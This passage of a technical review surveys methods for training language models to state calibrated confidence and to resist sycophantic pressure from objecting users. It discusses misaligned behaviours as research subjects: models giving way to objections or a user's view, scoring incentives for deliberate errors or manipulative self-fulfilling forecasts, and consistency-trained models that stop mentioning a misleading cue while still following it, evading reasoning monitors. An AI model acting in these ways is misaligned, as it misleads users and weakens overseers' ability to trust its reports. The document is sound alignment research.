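The best report is again q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² grows with p, the answer most likely to be right also has the highest expected reward. In the importer example, saying that the shipment needs a licence earns 0.49 on average, saying that it does not earns 0.09, and writing nonsense earns 0. A written answer is either right or wrong, so p here means how often the model is right on questions that it cannot tell apart from this one.

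The logarithmic score breaks this link between accuracy and reward. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under three schemes.

| Probability that the answer is right | Correctness only | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
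| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, an answer needs about a 65% chance of being right before it has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, while the one trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time. On HotpotQA, where the model usually had a good chance of being right, the two scores led to similar accuracy, 59.5% for the logarithmic score and 62.1% for the Brier score.

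The researchers also proved when a scoring rule is safe to use. At a given reported probability q, the rule can penalize a correct answer more than a wrong one, and the reward for correctness must be at least as large as that difference. Under the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. Under the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. A developer could still use the logarithmic score by limiting reports to between 1% and 99% and setting the reward for a correct answer to at least ln 99, or about 4.6.

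The table also suggests that RLCR, which uses the Brier score, gives a model relatively little reason to improve on questions it usually gets wrong. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the expected reward by only 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. When only correctness counts, either change adds 0.10. This weaker incentive on hard questions may explain some of the accuracy losses reported below.

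### Scoring an answer the model has already given

A developer can also prevent deliberate errors by having the model commit to its answer before the scoring starts. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first and then, in a separate step, rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 10. The logarithmic score applies only to the rating and not to the choice of answer, so the model gains nothing by answering badly. The researchers keep the resulting probabilities slightly above 0 and below 1 to avoid infinite losses.

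Damani and colleagues tested a similar restriction with the Brier score. They started from the model they had trained for accuracy and scored only the confidence and the passage about uncertainty. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other, or that a model already trained for accuracy is a poor starting point.

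Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning altogether. After the model has answered, they look at the probability the network gives to each possible confidence token from 0 to 100. The loss is

sum over i of (probability of token i) × (c − i/100)²

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it picked its confidence at random according to those probabilities. The average is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to p, because the expected Brier score rises with distance from p. The ideal model therefore always states its true chance of being right, rounded to the nearest whole percentage.

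Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the reports that the model samples, whereas this loss gives information about all 101 numbers at once. Li and colleagues needed 2,000 training examples and four minutes on four graphics processors. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) make the same choice in *Narrow Decision Models* for a model that sorts court documents. They note that when the correct labels are known, using a proper score directly as the loss leads to the same optimum as using the corresponding reward, without the random variation from sampling.

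Li and colleagues found that their trained Llama 3.1 8B was better calibrated when it stated its confidence after the answer (average error 0.11) than before it (0.18). This fits the finding by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues that models form an assessment as they finish answering. Training on numerical confidence also improved the model's hedging in words. It reduced the calibration error of phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" from 0.19 to 0.15, measured by having GPT-4o translate them into percentages.

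### Averaging over how much risk a user accepts

People differ in how sure they want a model to be before it answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, represent this with a threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), which is −4 at a threshold of 0.8. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

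The researchers first put a random threshold in each prompt and trained the model on this reward, but the model refused about equally often at every threshold. It refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

In their second design, the model answers every question and states a confidence q, and a separate rule withholds the answer if q is below t. The researchers rescale the rewards so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld one 2t − 1, which leaves the best decision unchanged at every threshold. They then average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, counting each equally. The average reward is

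2qc − q² = c − (q − c)²

This is the RLCR reward. Training on it amounts to training a model to serve users with every level of caution, which helps explain why a single threshold is not enough. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", which trains a model to judge only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half. The resulting model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of the RLCR model.

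Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)). These weights define the logarithmic score, and the average is a capped logarithmic score plus a reward for correctness. That reward is just large enough to meet the condition Damani and colleagues proved, so a model can't raise its expected reward by making deliberate errors.

### Rating the reasoning, or several answers

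In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model for two numbers: q, its confidence in its answer, and r, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. From the RLCR reward, they subtract a multiple of (q − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. This is meant to stop a model from being sure of an answer when it doubts the reasoning behind it.

With the extra terms, an honest report no longer earns the highest reward. If both multiples are 1, the reward is highest at q = p/(1 + p(1 − p)), so a model that is right 70% of the time does best by reporting 58%. Models trained with this method were nevertheless better calibrated than those trained with RLCR in Lee and Lee's tests. Most of the improvement came from the penalty on wrong answers, which by itself reduced the error outside the training domain from 0.20 to 0.15. In theory, this penalty alone should not affect q,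 because the model could avoid it by always reporting r as zero. It probably lowers q anyway because the model's values for q and r tend to rise and fall together.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list three answers, with a confidence for each, to questions that have more than one plausible answer. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier scores. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, the lists contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model.

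The method was less well calibrated on HotpotQA questions when the researchers had removed paragraphs needed to answer them. The three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the correct answer was among the three listed less than 30% of the time. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. A lower total would have earned a higher reward, but the model did not learn to give one during training.

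### Accuracy and calibration before and after training

The table compares results on questions like those used in training with results on other kinds of question. For RLCR, RL-ARC and the BeyondAIME problems, "before" means the same model trained only to answer correctly. In the other rows, it means the model before calibration training.

| Method and model | Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
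|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA (as in training) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (as in training) | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA (as in training) | 63.1% | 63.1% | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| | Medical exam questions | 50.7% | 51.6% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
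| | Common-sense questions | 68.6% | 71.6% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA (as in training) | 36.2% | 33.2% | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| | Four other sets | 65.6% | 63.6% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural calibration, Qwen3-4B | BeyondAIME mathematics (as in training) | 36.1% | 39.5% | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| | SimpleQA, obscure facts | 6.2% | 5.8% | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (as in training) | 56.9% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
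| | Six other sets | 47.6% | 47.3% | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The methods used different models and questions, and Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of calibration error, so the table's rows cannot be used to rank them. Lee and Lee provide a fairer comparison by training Qwen2.5-7B with each of three methods on the same mathematics problems. On questions outside mathematics, calibration error was 0.50 after training for correctness alone, 0.22 with behavioural calibration, 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC. These results also independently confirm that behavioural calibration and RLCR reduce calibration error.

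Calibration training usually caused little loss of accuracy, but there were exceptions. Lee and Lee trained a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It scored 52.1% on mathematics after RLCR, compared with 59.5% after training on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues found a different problem in a model that received some fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR. After training on mathematics, the model often worked out the right answer to a general question and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Its accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, and a one-line instruction not to put arbitrary numbers in that field raised it to 49.8%.

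Calibration was much better on familiar kinds of question than on new ones. A calibration error of about 0.2 means stated confidence typically differed from accuracy by 20 percentage points. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues' model was right about 6% of the time and had an error of 0.46, so its average confidence was roughly 50%. They describe its calibration there as comparable to that of much larger models from 2025, which is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45) but not of GPT-5 (0.10).

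A low calibration error also does not show that the probabilities are informative. A model that reported 62% for every HotpotQA question would be almost perfectly calibrated, because its overall accuracy is 62%, and would have a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21, so most of its improvement from 0.37 came from removing general overconfidence, and a small part from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and is 0.5 when confidence does not distinguish the two. RLCR's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training raised their model's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.59 to 0.86.

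On the common-sense questions in the table, calibration error did not improve, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated on common-sense questions because it claimed 85–100% confidence on everything and about 90% of its answers there happened to be right.

Training a model to state its confidence also carried over to new subjects better than reading confidence from its internal activity. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method with a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to predict whether an answer is right. The probe was slightly better calibrated on TriviaQA, but its error on medical questions was 0.21, almost twice that of the trained model. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a network that predicts the reward during training. Its error was 0.06 on BeyondAIME but 0.67 on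 SimpleQA.

The reward reduces error more than the instruction to think about uncertainty does. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

### Confidence after a user objects

None of the main experiments in these studies measured confidence after a user disputed the answer. Each test ended once the model had answered a question and stated its confidence. A model with a calibration error of 0.03 could still lower its stated confidence from 70% to 50% when a user asks "Are you sure?", and the published figures would not reflect the drop.

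Li and colleagues came closest to testing a second turn when they told models to revise any answer they had given less than 50% confidence. Their trained version of Qwen2.5-7B gained more accuracy from this than the untrained version, because a larger share of the answers it rated low were wrong. But the instruction expressed no disagreement with the answers, and the researchers did not measure how confidence changed. They name more complex conversations as an open question.

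Calibration training could plausibly make a model more or less susceptible to conversational pressure. A model that has already listed its doubts may learn less from a vague objection and so have less reason to change its stated probability. But these methods mostly teach overconfident models to lower their probabilities, and a model may also do this when a user sounds doubtful. The reward favours neither outcome because it doesn't depend on how the model's stated probability for a question changes under pressure.

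The experiments also used models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A developer could test for both effects by measuring a model's excess shift in response to a bare objection, before and after calibration training.

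## Why a proper score does not by itself stop manipulation

Training could also score a model's confidence after a user has objected, as well as before. This would penalise a model that lowers its confidence whenever someone asks "Are you sure?", provided that users in the training conversations ask this equally often whether the answer is right or wrong. If they object more often to wrong answers, the same score rewards the model for lowering its confidence when they object.

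### What the score rewards after an objection

Under a proper score, a model does best on average by reporting the probability that its answer is right given everything it has read, including the user's messages. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and users in the training data dispute 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they dispute 16 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so the best report after a dispute is 16/28, or 0.57. When the user doesn't dispute the answer, the best report is 64/72, or 0.89.

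A model that always reports 0.80 has an expected Brier score of 0.16. A model that reports 0.57 after an objection and 0.89 otherwise has an expected score of 0.14. Lower scores are better, so training favours the second model. The score is working as intended here, because these users' objections are evidence.

If a user disputes every answer, right or wrong, the objections carry no information, and the model's answers to that user are still right 80% of the time. But the objections look like those in the training data, so the model reports 0.57. Its expected Brier score rises to 0.16 + (0.80 − 0.57)², or about 0.21. If the user objects again and the model treats the second objection as independent of the first, it divides the odds by three once more and reports 0.31. The expected score is then 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time. Training on conversations in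 which users repeat themselves could correct the second update. If the training conversations never contain more than one objection, the score does not determine how the model responds to two.

Training on some users who always object helps only partly. If half the users always object and the other half behave as in the example, users dispute 60% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The best report after an objection is then 0.75 for a model that cannot tell the two groups apart. This is correct on average, but the report should be 0.80 for users who always object and 0.57 for the others.

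### How much real objections reveal

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied real chatbot conversations from the public WildChat collection in which the assistant had challenged something the user believed. Among users who replied, 19.3% pushed back when another language model judged the assistant correct, and 23.8% when it judged the assistant incorrect. At those rates, an objection should lower a probability of 0.80 that the assistant is correct only to 0.76.

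Using a language model to play the user, as developers often do, can make objections look more informative than they are. When GPT-6 Luna wrote the user's next message in the same conversations, it pushed back against 21.1% of correct challenges and 48.8% of incorrect ones, which would justify a drop to 0.63. The model sometimes corrected the view it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user restated the argument, while the simulated user explained what was wrong with it. Telling the simulator to rely only on what the user had shown barely changed how often it disputed incorrect challenges (53.7% before, 52.0% after).

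The size of this difference depends on who judges correctness. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a smaller set of challenges, real users had pushed back against 13.8% of the correct challenges and 26.6% of the incorrect ones. The simulator's rates were 25.4% and 49.5%. By this measure, the simulator objects almost twice as often as people do, but an objection from either justifies lowering a stated probability of 0.80 to the same 0.67. The real users were defending their own views, so their objections may be weaker evidence about correctness than objections to an ordinary factual answer.

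### Randomising objections in training

A developer can make objections uninformative by making them independent of correctness. If users object to right and wrong answers with the same probability a, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a/a = 1, so an objection does not change the best report. Moving the report away from this value by d then adds d² to the expected Brier score, which means the score now penalises giving way to objections, where before it rewarded it.

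Software would decide at random whether the simulated user objects, how often and in what tone, without using the answer key. It must also choose at random any rival answer that the user proposes. If the proposed answer is always wrong, the model learns that users' suggestions are false and will reject a correct one later. For multiple-choice questions, the software can avoid this by picking uniformly at random from the options the model did not choose. In the worst design, users object only to right answers. An objection then proves that the answer was right, so the model scores best by claiming certainty whenever a user asks "Are you sure?"

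Randomising also trains the model to ignore objections that carry information. In the example, ignoring objections worsens the average Brier score by 0.02 with users whose objections are informative and improves it by 0.05 with a user who always objects, so it is better to ignore them if more than 28% of users always object. That share could rise once people learn that objecting works.

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used a similar design to train models to agree or disagree with claims. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims and added a fictional user whose opinion was independent of the truth. They then fine-tuned Flan-PaLM models on the correct answers. The new training data contained no mathematics, but afterwards the larger models almost always rejected false sums such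 as 1 + 1 = 956446, even when the user endorsed them. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept all of the false sums.

Wei and colleagues first had to remove claims that a model got wrong without any user opinion. When they left those claims in, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. They suggest that if a model cannot distinguish true claims from false ones, the correct answers are effectively random, and it learns to answer at random. Asking for a probability should reduce this problem. When true and false claims are equally common, a proper score favors reporting 50% on an unfamiliar claim, with or without the user's opinion.

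No published study appears to have used a proper score to train a language model's stated confidence on conversations with randomised objections. Like RLCR, *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the Brier score to each response separately. Mohsin and colleagues train models under pressure, but their reward's five terms concern the position a model takes and how well it follows the evidence, and none is a calibration score.

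Zhang and colleagues came closest. They sent a model randomly drawn persuasive messages until it changed its answer, then trained a small network to estimate, from the model's internal activity, how likely its current answer was to be right at each turn. On trivia questions, the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence rose from 0.22 on the first turn to 0.42 on the second, while the small network's error fell from 0.05 to 0.02. But the training did not change the language model, so a user who asked it for a probability would still get the poorly calibrated one. The messages also stopped once the model changed its answer, so the network could learn from how many turns the model had kept its answer as well as from the question.

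### What an objection means depends on who makes it

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models messages from someone who wants to influence the listener. A sender knows a value, and a receiver who doesn't know it acts on the sender's message. Words have no fixed meaning in this model, so the receiver interprets a message by working out when the sender would send it. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy, the sender reveals only a range that contains the true value, and can reveal more when the two sides' interests are closer.

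A model scored with the Brier score fits the role of receiver well. Suppose an importer knows the true probability that a shipment needs no licence, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The model scores best by reporting that probability, but the importer wants the report to be 0.1 higher. If the model reported whatever figure it was given, the importer would add 0.1. The most the importer can credibly convey is whether the probability is below or above 0.3, and the model's best reports are then the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. When the probability is exactly 0.3, the importer wants a report of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so the importer never gains by naming the wrong range. If the importer wanted the report to be at least 0.25 higher, no message could convey any credible information about the probability.

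The theory assumes that the receiver knows the sender's strategy, but a model learns how to respond to objections during training, and users can change their behaviour afterwards. Someone who discovers that objecting lowers the model's stated probability can object every time. A human adviser would eventually notice that a client disputes everything, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier ones. Retraining on newer conversations would correct the model's response only after users had changed their behaviour.

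Models already seem to give an objection weight just because a user raises it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compared how often models accepted a counterargument when a user replied with it and when the models judged the same argument as neutral evaluators. All the models except GPT-4o-mini accepted it more often from the user. Casual, assertive objections could also be more persuasive than carefully reasoned ones, which is hard to justify unless confident people are right more often.

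### True evidence that someone has selected

A user can also mislead a model without saying anything false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes "cheap talk", in which people can lie freely, from verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but not lie. A user who pastes genuine documents into a conversation is in the second situation and can mislead the model by leaving out other documents.

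Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 that the shipment needs a licence. The importer has read five independent customs rulings, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer, and shows the model two that say no licence is necessary. What the model should report depends on how the importer chose them:

| How the importer chose the two rulings | Warranted probability |
|---|---|
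| Picked two of the five at random | 0.51 |
| Looked for any two that said no licence | 0.63 |
| Showed every ruling that said no licence | 0.78 |

In the last case, the three missing rulings must have been that the shipment needs a licence. Two genuine rulings that it doesn't need one should therefore raise the model's probability that it does, but a model that takes them at face value lowers it.

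In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths prove a general result about selected evidence, which in their model comes from a chatbot. A person picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable they think each one is, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot then generates an example that fits the hypothesis instead of drawing one from the real world, as an honest source would. The person updates by Bayes' rule as if the chatbot were honest. On average across the hypotheses people might choose and the examples they might receive, the probability of each hypothesis does not change, so people as a group get no closer to the truth. But anyone who keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis becomes increasingly certain of it.

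In a test of this, 557 people tried to guess a rule about three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave further examples. In the first three conditions below, the chatbot's instructions required its examples to follow the true rule.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
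|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The random examples helped most because they often did not fit a rule that was too narrow, such as "increases by 2". The difference between contradicting and confirming examples was statistically significant for confidence but not for finding the rule. The game was short and had low stakes, so the effect could differ for beliefs that people care about.

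The same reasoning applies when a user selects the evidence shown to the model. Someone who searches only for support for their view and pastes in the results gives the model a biased sample, even if every item is accurate. Randomising objections does not correct this bias. If a developer takes the evidence in training conversations from neutral sources, a proper score rewards the model for accepting it at face value. To learn to discount selected evidence, the model would need training conversations that have known correct answers and in which users select evidence as real users do.

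### Rewards that also favour agreement

Few developers train a chatbot on accuracy alone. Suppose the loss combines a Brier score with a penalty for distance from the user's view u, which has weight k. If the model's own probability is q and it reports r, the expected loss is

(r − q)² + q(1 − q) + k(r − u)²

The slope with respect to r is 2(r − q) + 2k(r − u), which is zero at

r = (q + ku)/(1 + k)

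If the model's own probability is 0.3, the user's view is 0.9 and k is 0.5, the best report is 0.5, which is a third of the way towards the user's view even though the user has supplied no evidence. Better knowledge does not fix this, because a model whose own probability is 0.02 still does best by reporting 0.31, which is even further from its own probability than in the first example. Someone who knew k and u could in principle recover the model's own probability, which in the first example is (1 + 0.5) × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.3. But real training combines many rewards and yields no single known value of k.

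OpenAI described a mixed reward of this sort after it withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too eager to please. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

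Employers face a similar problem. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm rewards them on subjective evaluations. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains that a boss who cannot check an employee's estimate can only compare it with their own, so the employee gains by finding out what the boss thinks. Such a boss should hide their opinion for as long as possible, but chatbot users often state theirs in the first message. Prendergast also found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. A developer could similarly remove the stated probability from a response before people rate it.

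*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports an experiment in which a reward for agreement had little effect on ordinary calibration. Qwen3-8B earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned up to half a point more for confident language. On 1,000 exam questions, its calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the paper's title overstates the result. The test measured confidence from token probabilities on questions that included no user opinion, but the formula above predicts a shift only when the user has expressed a view. A developer who checks calibration only on such questions could miss the effect of a mixed reward entirely.

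### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scores assume that a report does not affect what it predicts. This holds for trivia and customs law, but not always for questions about a user's own plans. A prediction that influences the outcome is called performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) counts such a prediction as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the event has the reported probability after the forecaster reports it.

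Suppose a manager asks whether a project will finish on time, and an optimistic answer encourages the team. If the report is 70%, the true chance is also 70%, and each 10 points added to the report raises the true chance by 2 points. The honest report of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.210. A report of 77% raises the true chance to only 71%, but it has a better expected score, 0.207, because the outcome is slightly easier to predict. If each 10 points raised the true chance by 4 points instead, a report of 100% would get the best expected score, even though the true chance would be only 82%.

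Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this weakness in some situations, and that under fairly general conditions the report with the best expected score is almost never honest. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap between that report and the true chance is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the report's distance from one half. In the project example, the gap equals this limit, which is 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05.

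The incentive can also favour a bad outcome. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers react by withdrawing money or leaving it in place. The true probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest reports are 10%, 60% and 90%, but the report with the best expected Brier score is 100%, which makes a run 95% likely. When there are only two outcomes, other scores can bring the best report arbitrarily close to an honest one, but only by penalizing errors at some probabilities far more heavily than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee this. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with two outcomes and audits.

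When a forecast can affect the outcome, forecasting what would happen under each possible action can help. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of an epidemic in which the government imposes distancing if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing prevents them. Any single forecast is wrong, but the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct.

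Ordinary proper scores still don't guarantee honest forecasts of this kind, because only the chosen action produces an outcome. Suppose plan A would succeed with 70% probability and plan B with 10%. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, the manager chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.21. If the forecaster claims that A has no chance, the manager chooses B, and the expected score improves to 0.09. Nobody tries A, so the false claim is never scored. The manager can remove this incentive by sometimes choosing at random, or by rewarding the forecaster for the plan's success as well as for accuracy, as Boeken and colleagues propose.

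A language model's incentive to manipulate outcomes depends on which outcomes it is trained on. The model cannot influence events that have already happened, so training on them does not reward influence. But if a developer trains the model on the results of advice it gave to real users, the model could score well by discouraging people from plans with uncertain results.

### No score once the model is in use

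A human forecaster usually expects the next forecast to earn payment or a better reputation too. A language model receives its score during training, and in normal use nobody scores its answer or adjusts its weights while it replies. Its behaviour in use depends on how it generalises from training, because two ways of behaving that produce the same reports in training get the same score.

Some resistance to pressure carries over to new situations. Wei and colleagues used a single fixed template for their training prompts and still improved the larger models' answers to false sums. Mohsin and colleagues reduced one type of sycophancy by up to 17 points without training on that form of pressure. Calibration carries over less reliably, since RLCR's calibration error was much larger on unfamiliar kinds of question even without pressure.

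*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on a flawed reward could behave as if a stricter one applied. Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, with s between 0.5 and 1.5, so accepting wrong answers earned more points whenever s was above 1. Each prompt described how much the evaluator rewarded agreement. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who gave no reward for false agreement, a case the model had never seen in training.

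The model's rate of false agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on the same rewards without the descriptions. But across nine training runs that differed only in their random seed, the model learned to follow the description in six and remained about as sycophantic as before training in the other three. A developer who uses such a method therefore has to test each trained model under pressure.

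## Training a model to answer the same with and without pressure

If users in the training conversations object more often to wrong answers, a proper score teaches the model to give way to objections. Consistency training avoids this because it never checks whether an answer was right. The developer asks a question without pressure, records the model's response, and trains the model to respond the same way when a user adds pressure. In the importer example, the model states 70% when nobody objects, so it would be trained to state 70% after "Really? Are you sure?", whether or not the shipment needs a licence.

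This method doesn't require anyone to know the outcome, so a developer can use it for forecasts and matters of opinion as well as exam questions. It makes a model's answers to the same question agree across conversations, which is a separate goal from making its answers to different questions logically consistent.

### Matching the model's words or its internal activity

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of the method. Each training example has a clean prompt, which is a multiple-choice question, and a wrapped prompt, which is the same question with a remark favoring a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

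Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the words of the response. The model first answers the clean prompt, and the developer saves this answer, y. Fine-tuning then makes y more likely after the wrapped prompt by minimising

loss = −log(probability of y given the wrapped prompt)

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the network's internal activity while it reads the prompt. Each layer of the network updates a long list of numbers, h, for every token. The loss is

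loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The average covers only the tokens that follow the user's remark, because those are the same in both prompts.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching internal activity could work by copying the activity from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped one. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. ACT raised the figure from 49% to 64%, about two-fifths of the gain from copying.

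The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that the user suggested on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the clean questions rose slightly in most cases and never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. But the reference answers need to come from the model itself. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

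### Learning from responses under pressure

BCT trains on finished clean answers, so the model never gets feedback on the responses it would actually give under pressure. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model respond to the wrapped prompt instead. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. Training then reduces

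log(probability of the token given the wrapped prompt) − log(probability under the frozen copy given the clean prompt)

This method heavily penalizes tokens that are likely only because of the user's remark. Averaged over three models, it reduced how often the model adopted the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. It also largely avoided BCT's side effects, which in one case included a 28-point drop in a model's score on a mathematics test.

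Training a model to reproduce a clean answer may also teach it to stop mentioning the user's suggestion while still following it, because the clean answer never mentions the suggestion. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that when a misleading cue changed the answer, models trained with BCT mentioned the cue much less often than the original models did. Someone who monitors a model's written reasoning for sycophancy would then miss more of it.

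Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. The model responds to each prompt many times, with and without the cue, and each response to the prompt with the cue earns

reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise, p is the share of responses that give it with the cue, and p₀ is the share without the cue. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, a response that gives the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.21 and any other response gets 0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as p approaches p₀. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can still mention the cue in its reasoning.

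Imran and colleagues trained two models on one kind of cue, a short argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five other kinds. For Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching and BCT reduced cue-following equally. For GPT-OSS 20B, only rate matching reduced it on average. BCT made that model worse when the prompt contained a wrong answer it had supposedly given earlier, the only multi-turn test. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of the cue for any of the five other kinds, although it did for GPT-OSS on the kind used in training. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but the model had to write 256 responses to each of the 64.

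### Which part of the network to match

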